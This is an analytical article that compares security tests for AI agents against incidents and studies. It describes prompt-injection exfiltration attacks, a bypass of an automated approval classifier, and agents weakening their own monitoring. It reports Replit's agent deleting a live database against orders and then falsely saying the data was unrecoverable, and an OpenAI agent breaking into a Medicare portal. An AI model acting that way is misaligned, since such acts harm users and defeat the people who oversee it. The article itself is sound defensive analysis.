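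OWASP has moved closer to Google on those fixed rules. Respan reports that the 2026 entry on excessive agency recommends sending privileged actions through a deterministic policy engine, which should check the intent and details of each action just before it runs. The details are easy to check, since software can compare a recipient with an approved list. Intent is much harder to check, and a fixed rule can use only a substitute for it, such as the tools the user's request called for.

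Google's email rule resembles Willison's trifecta test applied while the agent runs. Willison's test depends on whether the three elements could ever be present together in an agent, while Google's rule depends on what the agent has just read. Google's rule also covers only sources already known to be suspicious, and it applies whether or not the agent has seen anything private.

Combining this rule with CoSAI's suggestion about sensitive data would bring it much closer. Software outside the model would set one flag when the agent read text an outsider could have written, and another when it read private data. While both flags were set, the software would block every outbound action or ask the user to approve it. An agent that had read only public web pages could still fill in a form on one of them, and one that had read only the user's own notes could still email them to a colleague.

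This would help a mail assistant less than it seems to, because opening one message from a stranger sets both marks. From then on the user would have to approve each reply, and release 4 would behave like release 3. The assistant could act alone only on requests that don't start in the inbox, such as telling a colleague that the user is running late. The run-time version is more useful for a general assistant, because many of the requests it handles set only one mark.

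The trifecta has no equivalent of observability. Willison's finding would apply to release 4 even with complete logs, because the attacker may already have the mail by the time someone reads them. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, similarly called for enforceable controls over what AI systems can "access, decide and do" (OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition). A log doesn't enforce anything by itself, though it may help the company discover the theft and tell the user what the attacker took.

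Google wants actions to be labeled as part of observability. Those labels could help reviewers apply the combination tests, the trifecta and the Rule of Two, if the developer also labeled whether each tool returns text that outsiders can write and whether using it can send data out. Software could then check each new version against both tests. The developer would also have to label the app's display, because loading a remote image can send data out without a tool call.

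### What a reviewer can decide before launch

Following HackerDNA's advice to security testers produces most of the information these tests need. HackerDNA tells testers to list everything that enters the model's input and mark whatever an outsider can write, then list the tools and check the account behind each one. Finally, they should follow the model's answer to every place it ends up, such as a browser, an email template or a database query. This last step would reveal the remote images in release 2, which a list of tools would leave out.

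For OWASP's test, the reviewer also needs a statement of the task and a list of high-impact actions. Both should be written before the company designs the feature, or the developer can write them to fit it. With these, the reviewer can decide which functions and permissions to remove and where to require approval, often without running the product. HackerDNA points out that a read-only feature connected through an account with write access is a finding even before anyone has tried an attack. The reviewer cannot use OWASP's test to decide whether a power the task needs is worth its risk.

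The reviewer should also record which edition of the list they used. Respan notes that LLM06 was excessive agency in 2025 but is unbounded consumption (the uncontrolled use of computing resources) in 2026, so "passed LLM06" alone could refer to either.

To apply the trifecta, the reviewer needs to know what private data the assistant can reach, where its text comes from and every way that data can leave, but doesn't need a statement of the task. With that information, they can decide whether a planted instruction could lead to theft, but not how likely the theft is or how much the attacker would gain. Mistakes about outbound channels are the most serious, because a reviewer who overlooks a channel may approve a product that leaks mail. If they wrongly count a harmless function as a channel, the company may add a control it didn't need.

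Meta's rule requires the same information and some more. The reviewer has to know which tools change state, which systems are sensitive, when a session ends and whether any text stays in memory afterwards. They also have to check whether the model can, in practice, act without approval. They can then decide whether the assistant may work unsupervised.

Google's and CoSAI's principles are the hardest to check from a feature list because they concern how the whole system behaves. A reviewer can learn from a design document that the assistant is meant to ask before deleting files, but needs a working version to confirm that it does. The reviewer can then give the policy engine a forbidden action and see whether it blocks it, send a test email and check that the log includes the recipient, or ask for a summary and check that the sending tool is unavailable. Some requirements, such as CoSAI's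 continuing verification of the running system, can only be met after launch.

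## What recorded incidents say about each test

The 2026 edition of OWASP's list provides one check on these tests, because the project compared practitioners' opinions with a record of what had gone wrong. A reviewer can also take a product that failed and ask which test would have flagged it before launch.

### How OWASP used its incident data

According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Its classifiers sorted 6,639 of them by type of risk, and the remaining 14% or so lacked enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people, but they wanted the data to be able to move an entry when it differed widely from the vote.

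Some of these records are incidents only in a loose sense, because a vulnerability database lists flaws found in products whether or not anyone has used them to do harm. A simple count also gives a minor flaw the same weight as a disaster.

Excessive agency rose to third place partly because both the vote and the data ranked it high. The entry's content had barely changed, so NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a Japanese guide to the list, interprets the rise as a sign that predicted dangers are now appearing in practice. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which backs the project, called excessive agency the risk on which experts and the record "agree most clearly". But Citadelo reports that, according to OWASP itself, sensitive information disclosure is the only entry near the top on which the vote and the data fully agree.

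This agreement is good evidence that agents with too much power cause trouble, but weaker evidence that OWASP's test can identify the dangerous features in advance, because the classifiers read each record after something had gone wrong. The vote and the data are also not fully independent, since practitioners read about the same incidents that end up in the databases.

### Why prompt injection is nearly missing from the record

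Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten if ranked on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as explaining that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. Invicti says OWASP calls this a "defense effect" and considers it the main reason prompt injection kept first place.

The weights alone don't explain that result. If OWASP had averaged the two rankings using those weights, a risk that was first in the vote and eleventh in the data would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 and rank behind a risk that was second in both, which would score 2. Either prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin, or the project leaders also used their own judgement.

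Defences may be keeping incidents down, but Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If he is right, those defences are probably limits on what agents can reach rather than better models.

One other possible explanation is how people classify incidents. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese guide to the list, describes a diagram in which OWASP sorts the ten risks into ways in, amplifiers and final impacts. Excessive agency is mainly an amplifier, although it can also be a way in. A single theft of mail could therefore count as prompt injection (how the attacker got in), excessive agency (what made it worse) or sensitive information disclosure (the final impact). If the people classifying incidents tended to choose one of the last two, they would leave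 prompt injection out of the count even when it was the cause, and the other two would look more common.

Many cases may also never reach a database. A company can fix a flaw in its online service without filing a record, and a victim who sees only a normal summary may never learn that the assistant also sent their mail to a stranger. Criminals may also not have tried very hard, because stolen passwords and ordinary phishing still work. A low count of successful attacks could reflect strong defences, poor detection or a lack of interest among criminals. To tell these apart, OWASP would need to know how many attacks people attempted.

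By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record. Mend.io, which sells application security tools, concludes that practitioners focus too much on attackers and that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The first claim is a fair reading of the gap, but the second doesn't follow because the data counts incidents and doesn't measure their cost.

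Willison's trifecta does not cover a model that is simply wrong, and Meta says its rule doesn't either. OWASP's test for excessive agency covers that case, but only if the agent can act on its mistake.

### Seven cases

The table shows how seven products, as they stood before their incidents, would probably have fared on each test. In the first five cases, security researchers demonstrated data theft. In the last two, an agent caused trouble in real use.

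| Product | Lethal trifecta | OWASP's excessive agency | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server (2025) | Flagged | Flagged if the task concerns one repository | Flagged unless someone supervises |
| Notion 3.0 (2025) | Flagged | Probably passes | Flagged unless someone supervises |
| Google Antigravity (2025) | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged unless someone supervises |
| Claude Cowork (2026) | Flagged if the reviewer spots the channel | Debatable | Flagged unless someone supervises |
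| Claude's web fetch tool (2026) | Flagged if the reviewer doesn't rely on the address limits | Probably passes | Same as the trifecta |
| Replit's coding agent (2025) | No bearing on the deletion | Flagged | No bearing on the deletion |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal (2026) | Little bearing | Depends on the agent's task | Depends on what the agent could read and reach |

**GitHub's MCP server** connects an agent to a user's code repositories, some of them private. In May 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed that a stranger could post a hostile issue (a bug report or request) in a user's public repository. When the user then asked the agent to look at the open issues, the agent copied information from a private repository into the public one.

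The trifecta easily flags this attack, because one set of tools supplied all three elements. The result under OWASP's test depends on what access the agent needs for its job. An agent reading issues in one repository doesn't need access to the others, but a general coding assistant might. According to NTTデータ先端技術, the 2026 list gives this kind of attack as an example under prompt injection, citing Invariant Labs. Someone who reads only the excessive agency entry could miss it, even though narrower access would have prevented the theft.

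Notion 3.0 added agents to Notion, a popular app for notes and company documents, in September 2025. Within days, the security firm CodeIntegrity showed that hidden text in a PDF could make an agent collect confidential client details and send them out through its web search tool.

Of these cases, this one supports the trifecta most strongly. A workspace assistant has good reasons to search the web, so a reviewer looking for unnecessary powers would probably have left the search tool in. The tool would fail OWASP's test only if the developer treated each request as a separate task, since summarising a PDF doesn't require searching the web.

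Google launched **Antigravity**, a coding tool, in November 2025. The security firm PromptArmor found that a hostile web page could make its agent collect passwords from the user's project and send them to an attacker. A setting stopped the agent's file reader from opening the file with the passwords, but the agent could open it through the command line. The agent's browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included one that lets anyone record the requests they receive.

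Here the two approaches would have led to different repairs. A reviewer using the trifecta would look for a way for data to leave and find the recording site. A reviewer using OWASP's test would ask why a coding agent needed that site, and why the command line could read a file the user had put off limits. Either repair would have stopped this theft. The product also fell short of the limited powers Google had called for in its own principles six months earlier.

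**Claude Cowork** is Anthropic's agent for working with files on a user's computer. It runs in an isolated environment that, at launch in January 2026, could contact only a short list of addresses, including Anthropic's service for developers. PromptArmor showed that a malicious document could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service.

A reviewer could easily have misjudged this case, because the network limits appear to close the outbound channel and traffic to the developer's own servers seems safe. Complete mediation, OWASP's advice that the receiving system check every request, would not necessarily have helped either. The attacker was a paying customer who was allowed to upload files, so the request the service received was valid. Meta's rule works better here because Cowork can change the user's files, which gives it Meta's third property even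 if the reviewer misses the outbound channel.

**Claude's web fetch tool** failed in a similar way in July 2026, when a researcher used a series of links to get past Anthropic's limits on web addresses. The tool had no surplus function under OWASP's test, because its only purpose was to open web pages. A reviewer using the trifecta would flag the tool only if they counted every web request as an outbound channel and disregarded the limits.

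Cowork and the web fetch tool each had a control that closed the obvious route but left a less obvious one open. They show that most of the work in applying the trifecta is deciding whether a channel is really closed. A company that used the test carelessly could have passed both products, so they are not clear successes for Willison's rule, but they do support his advice to remove an element completely where possible.

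In July 2025, **Replit's coding agent** deleted a live database without any attacker being involved. The software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application, and the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The data was recoverable, although the agent had told him it wasn't.

OWASP's test fits this case almost perfectly. The agent could delete live records while it was still building the application, and the only safeguard was an instruction that the model could ignore. Google's paper would also require confirmation before a deletion of this size. The trifecta and Meta's rule do not help here because no attacker was involved.

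**The Medicare breach** is harder to classify. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

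The trifecta is about strangers stealing data that a user has given an agent. In this case the agent was the intruder, and the data belonged to people who had nothing to do with it. A reviewer working from a list of tools would not have found "Medicare portal" on it, but might have found open internet access. OWASP's test would then require the reviewer to ask whether the agent's task needed that access. If it did, only limits on autonomy would be left, such as a rule that the agent must stop when a site refuses it access.

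All the tests have a weakness when a reviewer applies them to a feature list, because they rely on the developer knowing what the agent can reach. An agent that can find its own way into other systems has more access than its documentation shows, so the reviewer would have to consider the access it could obtain as well as the access the company gave it.

### Selection

The trifecta's good record on theft partly follows from how the test is defined. Planted text can't make an agent leak private data unless all three elements are present, so a reviewer using the test is unlikely to miss a theft of this kind unless they overlook one of the elements. A few more cases like these would therefore add very little evidence that the test works.

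The people who publish these cases are also looking for this type of flaw. A researcher can demonstrate a theft with a test account and a hidden sentence in a document, and the result is easy to explain. It is much harder to demonstrate that an agent will one day misunderstand a request and delete the wrong folder. Willison's collection consists of exfiltration attacks, so it can't show how common they are compared with other failures.

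Cases of error and overreach favour OWASP for a similar reason. Its definition covers damaging actions whatever the cause, so it fits nearly any story about an agent that did something destructive. Researchers arranged the five thefts to show what could happen, whereas Lemkin did lose access to his database and someone's agent did enter the Medicare portal. The demonstrations reveal weaknesses before criminals use them, but they provide little evidence of how often users have been harmed.

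Commercial interests may also affect which cases are published. PromptArmor supports OWASP's project and sells security services. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam and advises reading his argument with both of his roles in mind. The published cases are therefore the ones somebody had a reason to look for, though this doesn't make the findings wrong, since other people can repeat a demonstration.

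### Hindsight

Many coding agents have the power to delete a database and never misuse it, and some of their users need it. That power looks excessive once an agent has deleted a database. But if a reviewer calls a power excessive only because it led to harm, they can use OWASP's test to explain any accident afterwards but not to predict one.

One way to guard against this is to ask whether the developer could have removed the power without losing anything the user wanted. Replit could have, so it is fair to say that it failed the test. After the deletion, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Developers had done this for decades before anyone used a coding agent, so a reviewer could have asked for it before launch.

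GitHub's case is less clear. Restricting the agent to one repository per session would have prevented the theft, but some users want an agent that can work across several. Knowing about the theft makes it too easy to conclude that their convenience wasn't worth the risk.

The trifecta also looks better in hindsight. Anthropic's own service is obviously an outbound channel once you have read PromptArmor's report, but the trifecta should be judged by whether a reviewer with only the design documents would have identified it as one.

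### What a fair comparison would need

These cases are all failures, so they can't show how often each test flags a harmless feature. Suppose 1,000 assistant features launch and 20 of them cause serious harm. One test flags 600 features, including 18 of the harmful ones, and another flags 100, including 12. The first test catches more of the harmful features, but only 3% of its warnings are correct, compared with 12% for the second. A company might reasonably prefer either test, but the first would look better if the company examined only the 20 harmful features.

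A fair study would start with a sample of features chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. At least two reviewers would independently apply each test to the same design documents, writing down the agent's task before judging what exceeded it. Researchers would then follow every feature for a fixed period, including those no test had flagged.

Incident records would need to include how many people used each feature, because a popular product will have more incidents than an obscure one with the same flaws. They would also need to include the number of attempted attacks, the severity of any harm and whether an attacker or a mistake caused the incident. Each incident should allow several labels, so that a theft could count as both prompt injection and excessive agency. OWASP could label its existing records this way.

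The hardest problem is that a useful test changes the outcome. If a reviewer flags a feature and the company adds a safeguard that works, no incident follows and the warning looks like a false alarm. This is OWASP's defence effect within a single product. Researchers could reduce the problem by recording which safeguards the company added and attacking copies of the product with and without them.

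## Whether approval prompts, automated review and logs reduce the risk

Companies often add a safeguard when they add a risky feature, and the tests differ on how much that safeguard should count. OWASP, Meta, and Díaz, Kern and Olive all accept human approval as a safeguard for risky actions, but CoSAI warns that companies can rely on it too much. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of how well people review approval requests, and tests of an AI system that reviews an agent's actions instead.

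### The argument over human approval

The best reason to ask the user is that only the user knows what they meant. Someone who tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches" may mean the old versions of the code on their own laptop, while the agent deletes the ones on a shared server. Software has to infer which branches the user meant, but the user can settle it with one click. A confirmation screen outside the model also still works after an attacker has taken over the model.

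CoSAI objects mostly to the quantity of approval requests, because constant requests slow agents down and tire reviewers. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe another problem, in which confident, polished explanations misled people into approving harmful actions. OWASP's list for agents treats this as a separate risk, human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09). Even a careful user may approve a bad action if the agent describes it misleadingly.

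OWASP and CoSAI take similar positions on when to involve people: OWASP wants approval only for high-impact actions, and CoSAI would still involve people in high-risk or unusual events. They differ on what a reviewer should conclude from a confirmation step. Under OWASP's test, the step resolves a finding of excessive autonomy, but if CoSAI is right, it may do little to reduce the risk for a user who sees fifty such requests a day.

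### The approval study

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default it used to ask permission before doing either. In "auto mode", an AI system reviews the agent's actions and the user sees far fewer permission requests.

Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which means many users have stopped reviewing commands.

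For the study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

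About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. This supports CoSAI's warning about fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to click.

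Auto mode allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If a person had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89% to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers protecting their employer's database might read requests more carefully. The dangerous request also arrived in a stream of routine ones, which is the kind of approval CoSAI criticises, so the study can't show how people would treat a single request before a large payment. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, but the difference suggests that they do think about larger decisions.

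Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the study, because users chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different work.

These results are a problem for OWASP's 2025 wording, which requires a human to approve high-impact actions. A coding agent that asked its user about every command would meet that requirement, while the same agent in auto mode would fail it, even though auto mode stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands in the study. Both versions could pass Meta's rule, which also allows other reliable means of validation, but Meta doesn't say how reliable they must be.

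### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the original version worked. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the user's project, went ahead without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, went to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one:

1. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations and everything the agent has read, so neither a persuasive agent nor a hostile web page can argue with the classifier.
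2. A quick first pass answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. Used alone, it would block 8.5% of harmless actions.
3. If the first pass objects, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step. This cuts the false alarms to 0.4%.
4. If the classifier still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

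A separate check scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack it.

Someone at Anthropic once asked Claude for read-only access to billing records. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it. OWASP would call such a role an excessive permission, but the agent chose it while working, so nobody could have found it by checking a list of tools before launch.

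When the early version missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Users can easily say whether they agreed, so human approval is worth keeping when their consent is unclear.

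### How much the miss rate varies

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of auto mode on tasks with a clear goal but an unclear scope or level of risk. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones, which Anthropic used to improve the classifier. The results vary enormously:

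| Test | What auto mode had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version | 52 dangerous actions from real staff sessions | 17% |
| Anthropic, early version | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions beyond what the user had authorised, in ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Apollo Research, before improvements | Artificial attacks | 12% |
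| Apollo Research, after improvements | Artificial attacks | 7% |
| Approval study | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to a different kind of task, not to an error in Anthropic's figures. Part of the gap arose because auto mode did not review edits to project files, which made up 37% of the actions that changed something. Agents that lacked the usual command for a job often edited a file to get the same effect. But the classifier also missed 70% of the harmful actions it did review, and it blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

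A feature review therefore needs more than a single miss rate. "Clearly dangerous" commands are easier to recognise than a reasonable command aimed at the wrong server, so a company that tests only the first kind will underestimate its miss rate.

A command's text may also not be enough to judge it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A person who sees only the command can't tell the difference either.

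Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. With no approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% in auto mode. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with a reviewer that first checked the command's effects in an isolated environment, the rate fell to 6.9%. That reviewer blocked only 2% of the harmless tasks.

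The team ran auto mode with other companies' models, so these figures don't show how well it works with Claude. The team also didn't test an attacker who adapted to the new reviewer, for instance by writing a program that behaves well when it detects the isolated environment. Still, the results are a practical reason to show reviewers what an action will do. For the mail assistant, an approval screen should display the full reply and its recipients, because "Send reply to customer?" doesn't show that the reply contains confidential prices.

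### What zero successes can show

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The firm wrote 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would cause irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

Zero successes don't prove that the true rate is zero. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

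*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, because an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, *n* would be 72 and the bound would be about 4%. The right figure is between the two. An attacker who sent independent messages would have an even chance of at least one success after 167 attempts at the lower rate, or 17 at the higher one.

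Even these bounds hold only for attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and, unlike a real attacker, didn't revise them when they failed against the newer ones. In the experiments by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, defences with reported attack success rates near zero mostly failed against attacks adapted to them.

The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself. With permission checks off and no other safeguards, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. Auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent, so most of the protection came from the models.

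The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that automated review works. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access in Codex, and 5.8% when Codex's automated reviewer was on. The reviewer cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, although OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

### Whether good review makes the capability tests too strict

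Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also doubted that any reviewer could stop an attack that looks like ordinary work. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests. Developers often do this, but the program that fetches these files also steals the user's data.

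Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to bypass auto mode that worked in at least three of every five runs, though Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that Rehberger ran each version only five times. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first treated this as a prompt injection but accepted a reader's correction that the model had never followed hostile instructions. Statistics from a test made up only of prompt injections would therefore not cover such an attack.

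If automated review is as good as Anthropic's figures suggest, a test based only on capabilities, such as the trifecta, overstates the risk. It gives the same result for an agent with no safeguards as for one whose reviewer blocks nearly every attack. A company that followed it strictly might give up a useful feature to avoid a very unlikely theft.

That argument is strong for accidents, because an agent that misunderstands a request doesn't try hundreds of variations until one gets past the reviewer. If a reviewer stops 83% of an agent's dangerous mistakes, the company can reasonably count that as a large reduction in risk.

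It is much weaker for theft. An attacker can subscribe to the same product, practise in private until a message works, and then send that message to thousands of people, so the average success rate across all the drafts no longer matters. Auto mode is also becoming a more attractive target. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan by mid-November 2026, so a working attack would reach more users than it would have a year earlier.

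A reviewer should therefore count automated review as protection against accidents, but should not use it to dismiss a trifecta finding when the data is valuable enough to attract a determined attacker. Rehberger advised running unattended agents in an isolated environment with limited network access and no access to passwords or home folders, and Willison endorsed this advice. These measures limit what the agent can reach, so they still help when automated review is wrong. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

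### What logs can do before and after harm

OWASP treats logging only as a way to limit damage, while Google and CoSAI make observability a core principle. They disagree less than it seems, because logs can serve different purposes depending on who or what reads them and when.

A policy engine can use the log before harm occurs to decide whether to allow the next action, for instance by adding up earlier purchases to enforce a budget. Auto mode's classifier also relies on a record, comparing each proposed action with the user's earlier messages and the agent's earlier tool calls.

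More detail doesn't always improve these decisions, so a company that logs everything may still need to choose carefully what its reviewer sees. When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's explanations and tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. Wu and colleagues condensed a typical record of about 62 kilobytes into a report of under one kilobyte, keeping mainly file changes, attempted connections, visible output and access to passwords.

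A log helps people find out what happened after harm occurs and repair what they can. If the mail assistant has sent a stranger a password-reset link, the log can show which account is at risk, and the user may be able to secure it before the stranger takes it over. If the assistant has deleted files, the log shows which ones to restore from a backup. If it has leaked medical records, the company can warn the patients but can't make the information private again.

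Wu and colleagues' results show that the timing of a review can matter a great deal. They tested YoloFS, a system that lets a command run, then shows the agent a summary of the changes and lets it undo them. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 7.8% when a separate reviewer saw the effects before they became permanent. Timing wasn't the only difference, because YoloFS also left the agent to judge its own work. But on another set of tasks, which included leaks, YoloFS did no better than no approval at all. The researchers explain that nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

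A reviewer can count a log as part of a preventive control if the design names the software that will read it before each risky action and specifies what that software can block. If a security team reads the log the next morning, it can limit the damage but not prevent the action, as OWASP says. In both cases, the developer has to keep the log and the monitoring software out of the agent's reach. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to supervise them. CoSAI recommends logs that nobody can alter afterwards, but these preserve only what the system recorded, so the agent must also be unable to switch the recording off.

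## Whether developers cite the criteria when they launch features

In six launch documents published between July 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI and Google did not mention testing a new feature against OWASP's list or Google's principles, although most of the six contain ideas very close to those tests. A company that had done such testing could mention it in one sentence of a launch document, such as an announcement, a help page, a security post or a system card.

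### Six launch documents

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced an agent that could use a web browser, a terminal and the user's connected apps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the agent's safety tests. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced a web browser with the agent built in, which OpenAI has since retired. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a project across someone's apps and files.

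The other two documents are Google's. Google (2025) announced its coding tool Antigravity in a post for developers. Less than three weeks later, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the protections around the browser's new agent.

None of the six documents contains the words "OWASP", "excessive agency", "SAIF", "CoSAI", "lethal trifecta" or "Rule of Two". The table shows which documents use one of the ideas without naming it and which one uses none of them.

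| Feature | Document | Outcome | Nearest idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Announcement, 17 July 2025 | Same idea, no name | Users should disconnect apps that a task doesn't need |
| ChatGPT agent | System card, 17 July 2025 | Same idea, no name | Having more tools at once can make an attack worse |
| Atlas | Announcement, 21 October 2025 | Same idea, no name | The agent can't run code in the browser, download files or reach other apps |
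| Antigravity | Announcement, 20 November 2025 | Neither | Users check the agent's work through plans and screenshots |
| Chrome's agent | Security post, 8 December 2025 | Same idea, no name | The agent may use only sites related to its task |
| ChatGPT Work | Announcement, 9 July 2026 | Same idea, no name | Users and administrators limit what it can reach and do |

"No name" means only that that document contains none of the six terms. The company may have used them on another page or in an internal review.

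Some of these omissions mean little because the criteria were new or not yet published. Meta published the Rule of Two ten days after Atlas came out, so OpenAI couldn't have cited it in its first three documents. Willison named the trifecta only a month before ChatGPT agent launched. But OWASP's entry and SAIF both date from 2023, so either company could have cited them in every document.

Six documents from two companies also can't show what Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft put in their own documents. People at Anthropic who work on these features do know the vocabulary. Willison quotes a tweet by Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar about the company's August 2026 post on auto mode: "we should have called this post 'defeating the lethal trifecta'".

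Dots, OpenAI's proactive personal agents, are newer than anything in the table. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reported their launch on 29 September, and OpenAI opened them to more subscribers on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that detects a price drop on a TV the user bought recently, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". OWASP recommends this approval step.

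According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), the same update let dots sign in to websites with ChatGPT's password manager and make purchases for American Plus subscribers with their approval. The sign-in feature deserves closer review than the purchasing feature because it can give an agent that also reads the web access to private accounts.

### How close the unnamed ideas come

Parker's post on Chrome is the closest match. Suppose a user asks the agent to find a recipe on one site and put the ingredients in a shopping cart on another. Chrome's design works roughly like this:

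1. The planning model, which has read the recipe page, proposes opening the grocery site.
2. A separate check decides whether that site is relevant to the task. The check never sees the contents of web pages, so a hostile recipe can't address it directly.
3. If the site passes, Chrome puts it on one of two lists for the session. One is for sites the agent may only read, and the other is for sites where it may also click and type.
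4. The agent can pass on what it has read only to sites on the second list.

If the recipe page contained an instruction to open the user's webmail, the check should block it, because webmail has nothing to do with groceries. A fixed rule also limits the web addresses the model writes to known, public ones, so that an attacker can't hide stolen text in them. Chrome's first version kept only the second list.

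This is very similar to Google's May 2025 proposal that an agent's permissions should change with each request. Willison doubted that anyone could build this without a second AI system, which a hostile email might also manipulate. Chrome does use a second model to judge new sites, but Parker's answer is to keep web content away from that model. The protection is incomplete because the planning model has read the hostile page and still writes the proposals, so an attacker might get it to propose a malicious site that looks like a grocery shop.

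The rest of Google's principles also appear. The agent keeps a work log that the user can watch, and the user can pause it, stop it or take over. It must ask before it opens a banking or medical site on a fixed list, or signs in with a saved password. Parker writes that it "will try to pause" for permission before it buys something or sends a message. This weaker wording is probably accurate, since some of these checks depend on models.

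OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent contains a rough version of the combination test. OpenAI writes that prompt injection could do more damage than in earlier launches because the agent has more tools available at once. It therefore switched off ChatGPT's memory at launch so that an attacker couldn't steal data from it. It also limited the terminal to fetching images, certain datasets and related information. OpenAI doesn't list the image addresses that the terminal may request, so a reader can't tell whether an attacker could still use the terminal to send data out.

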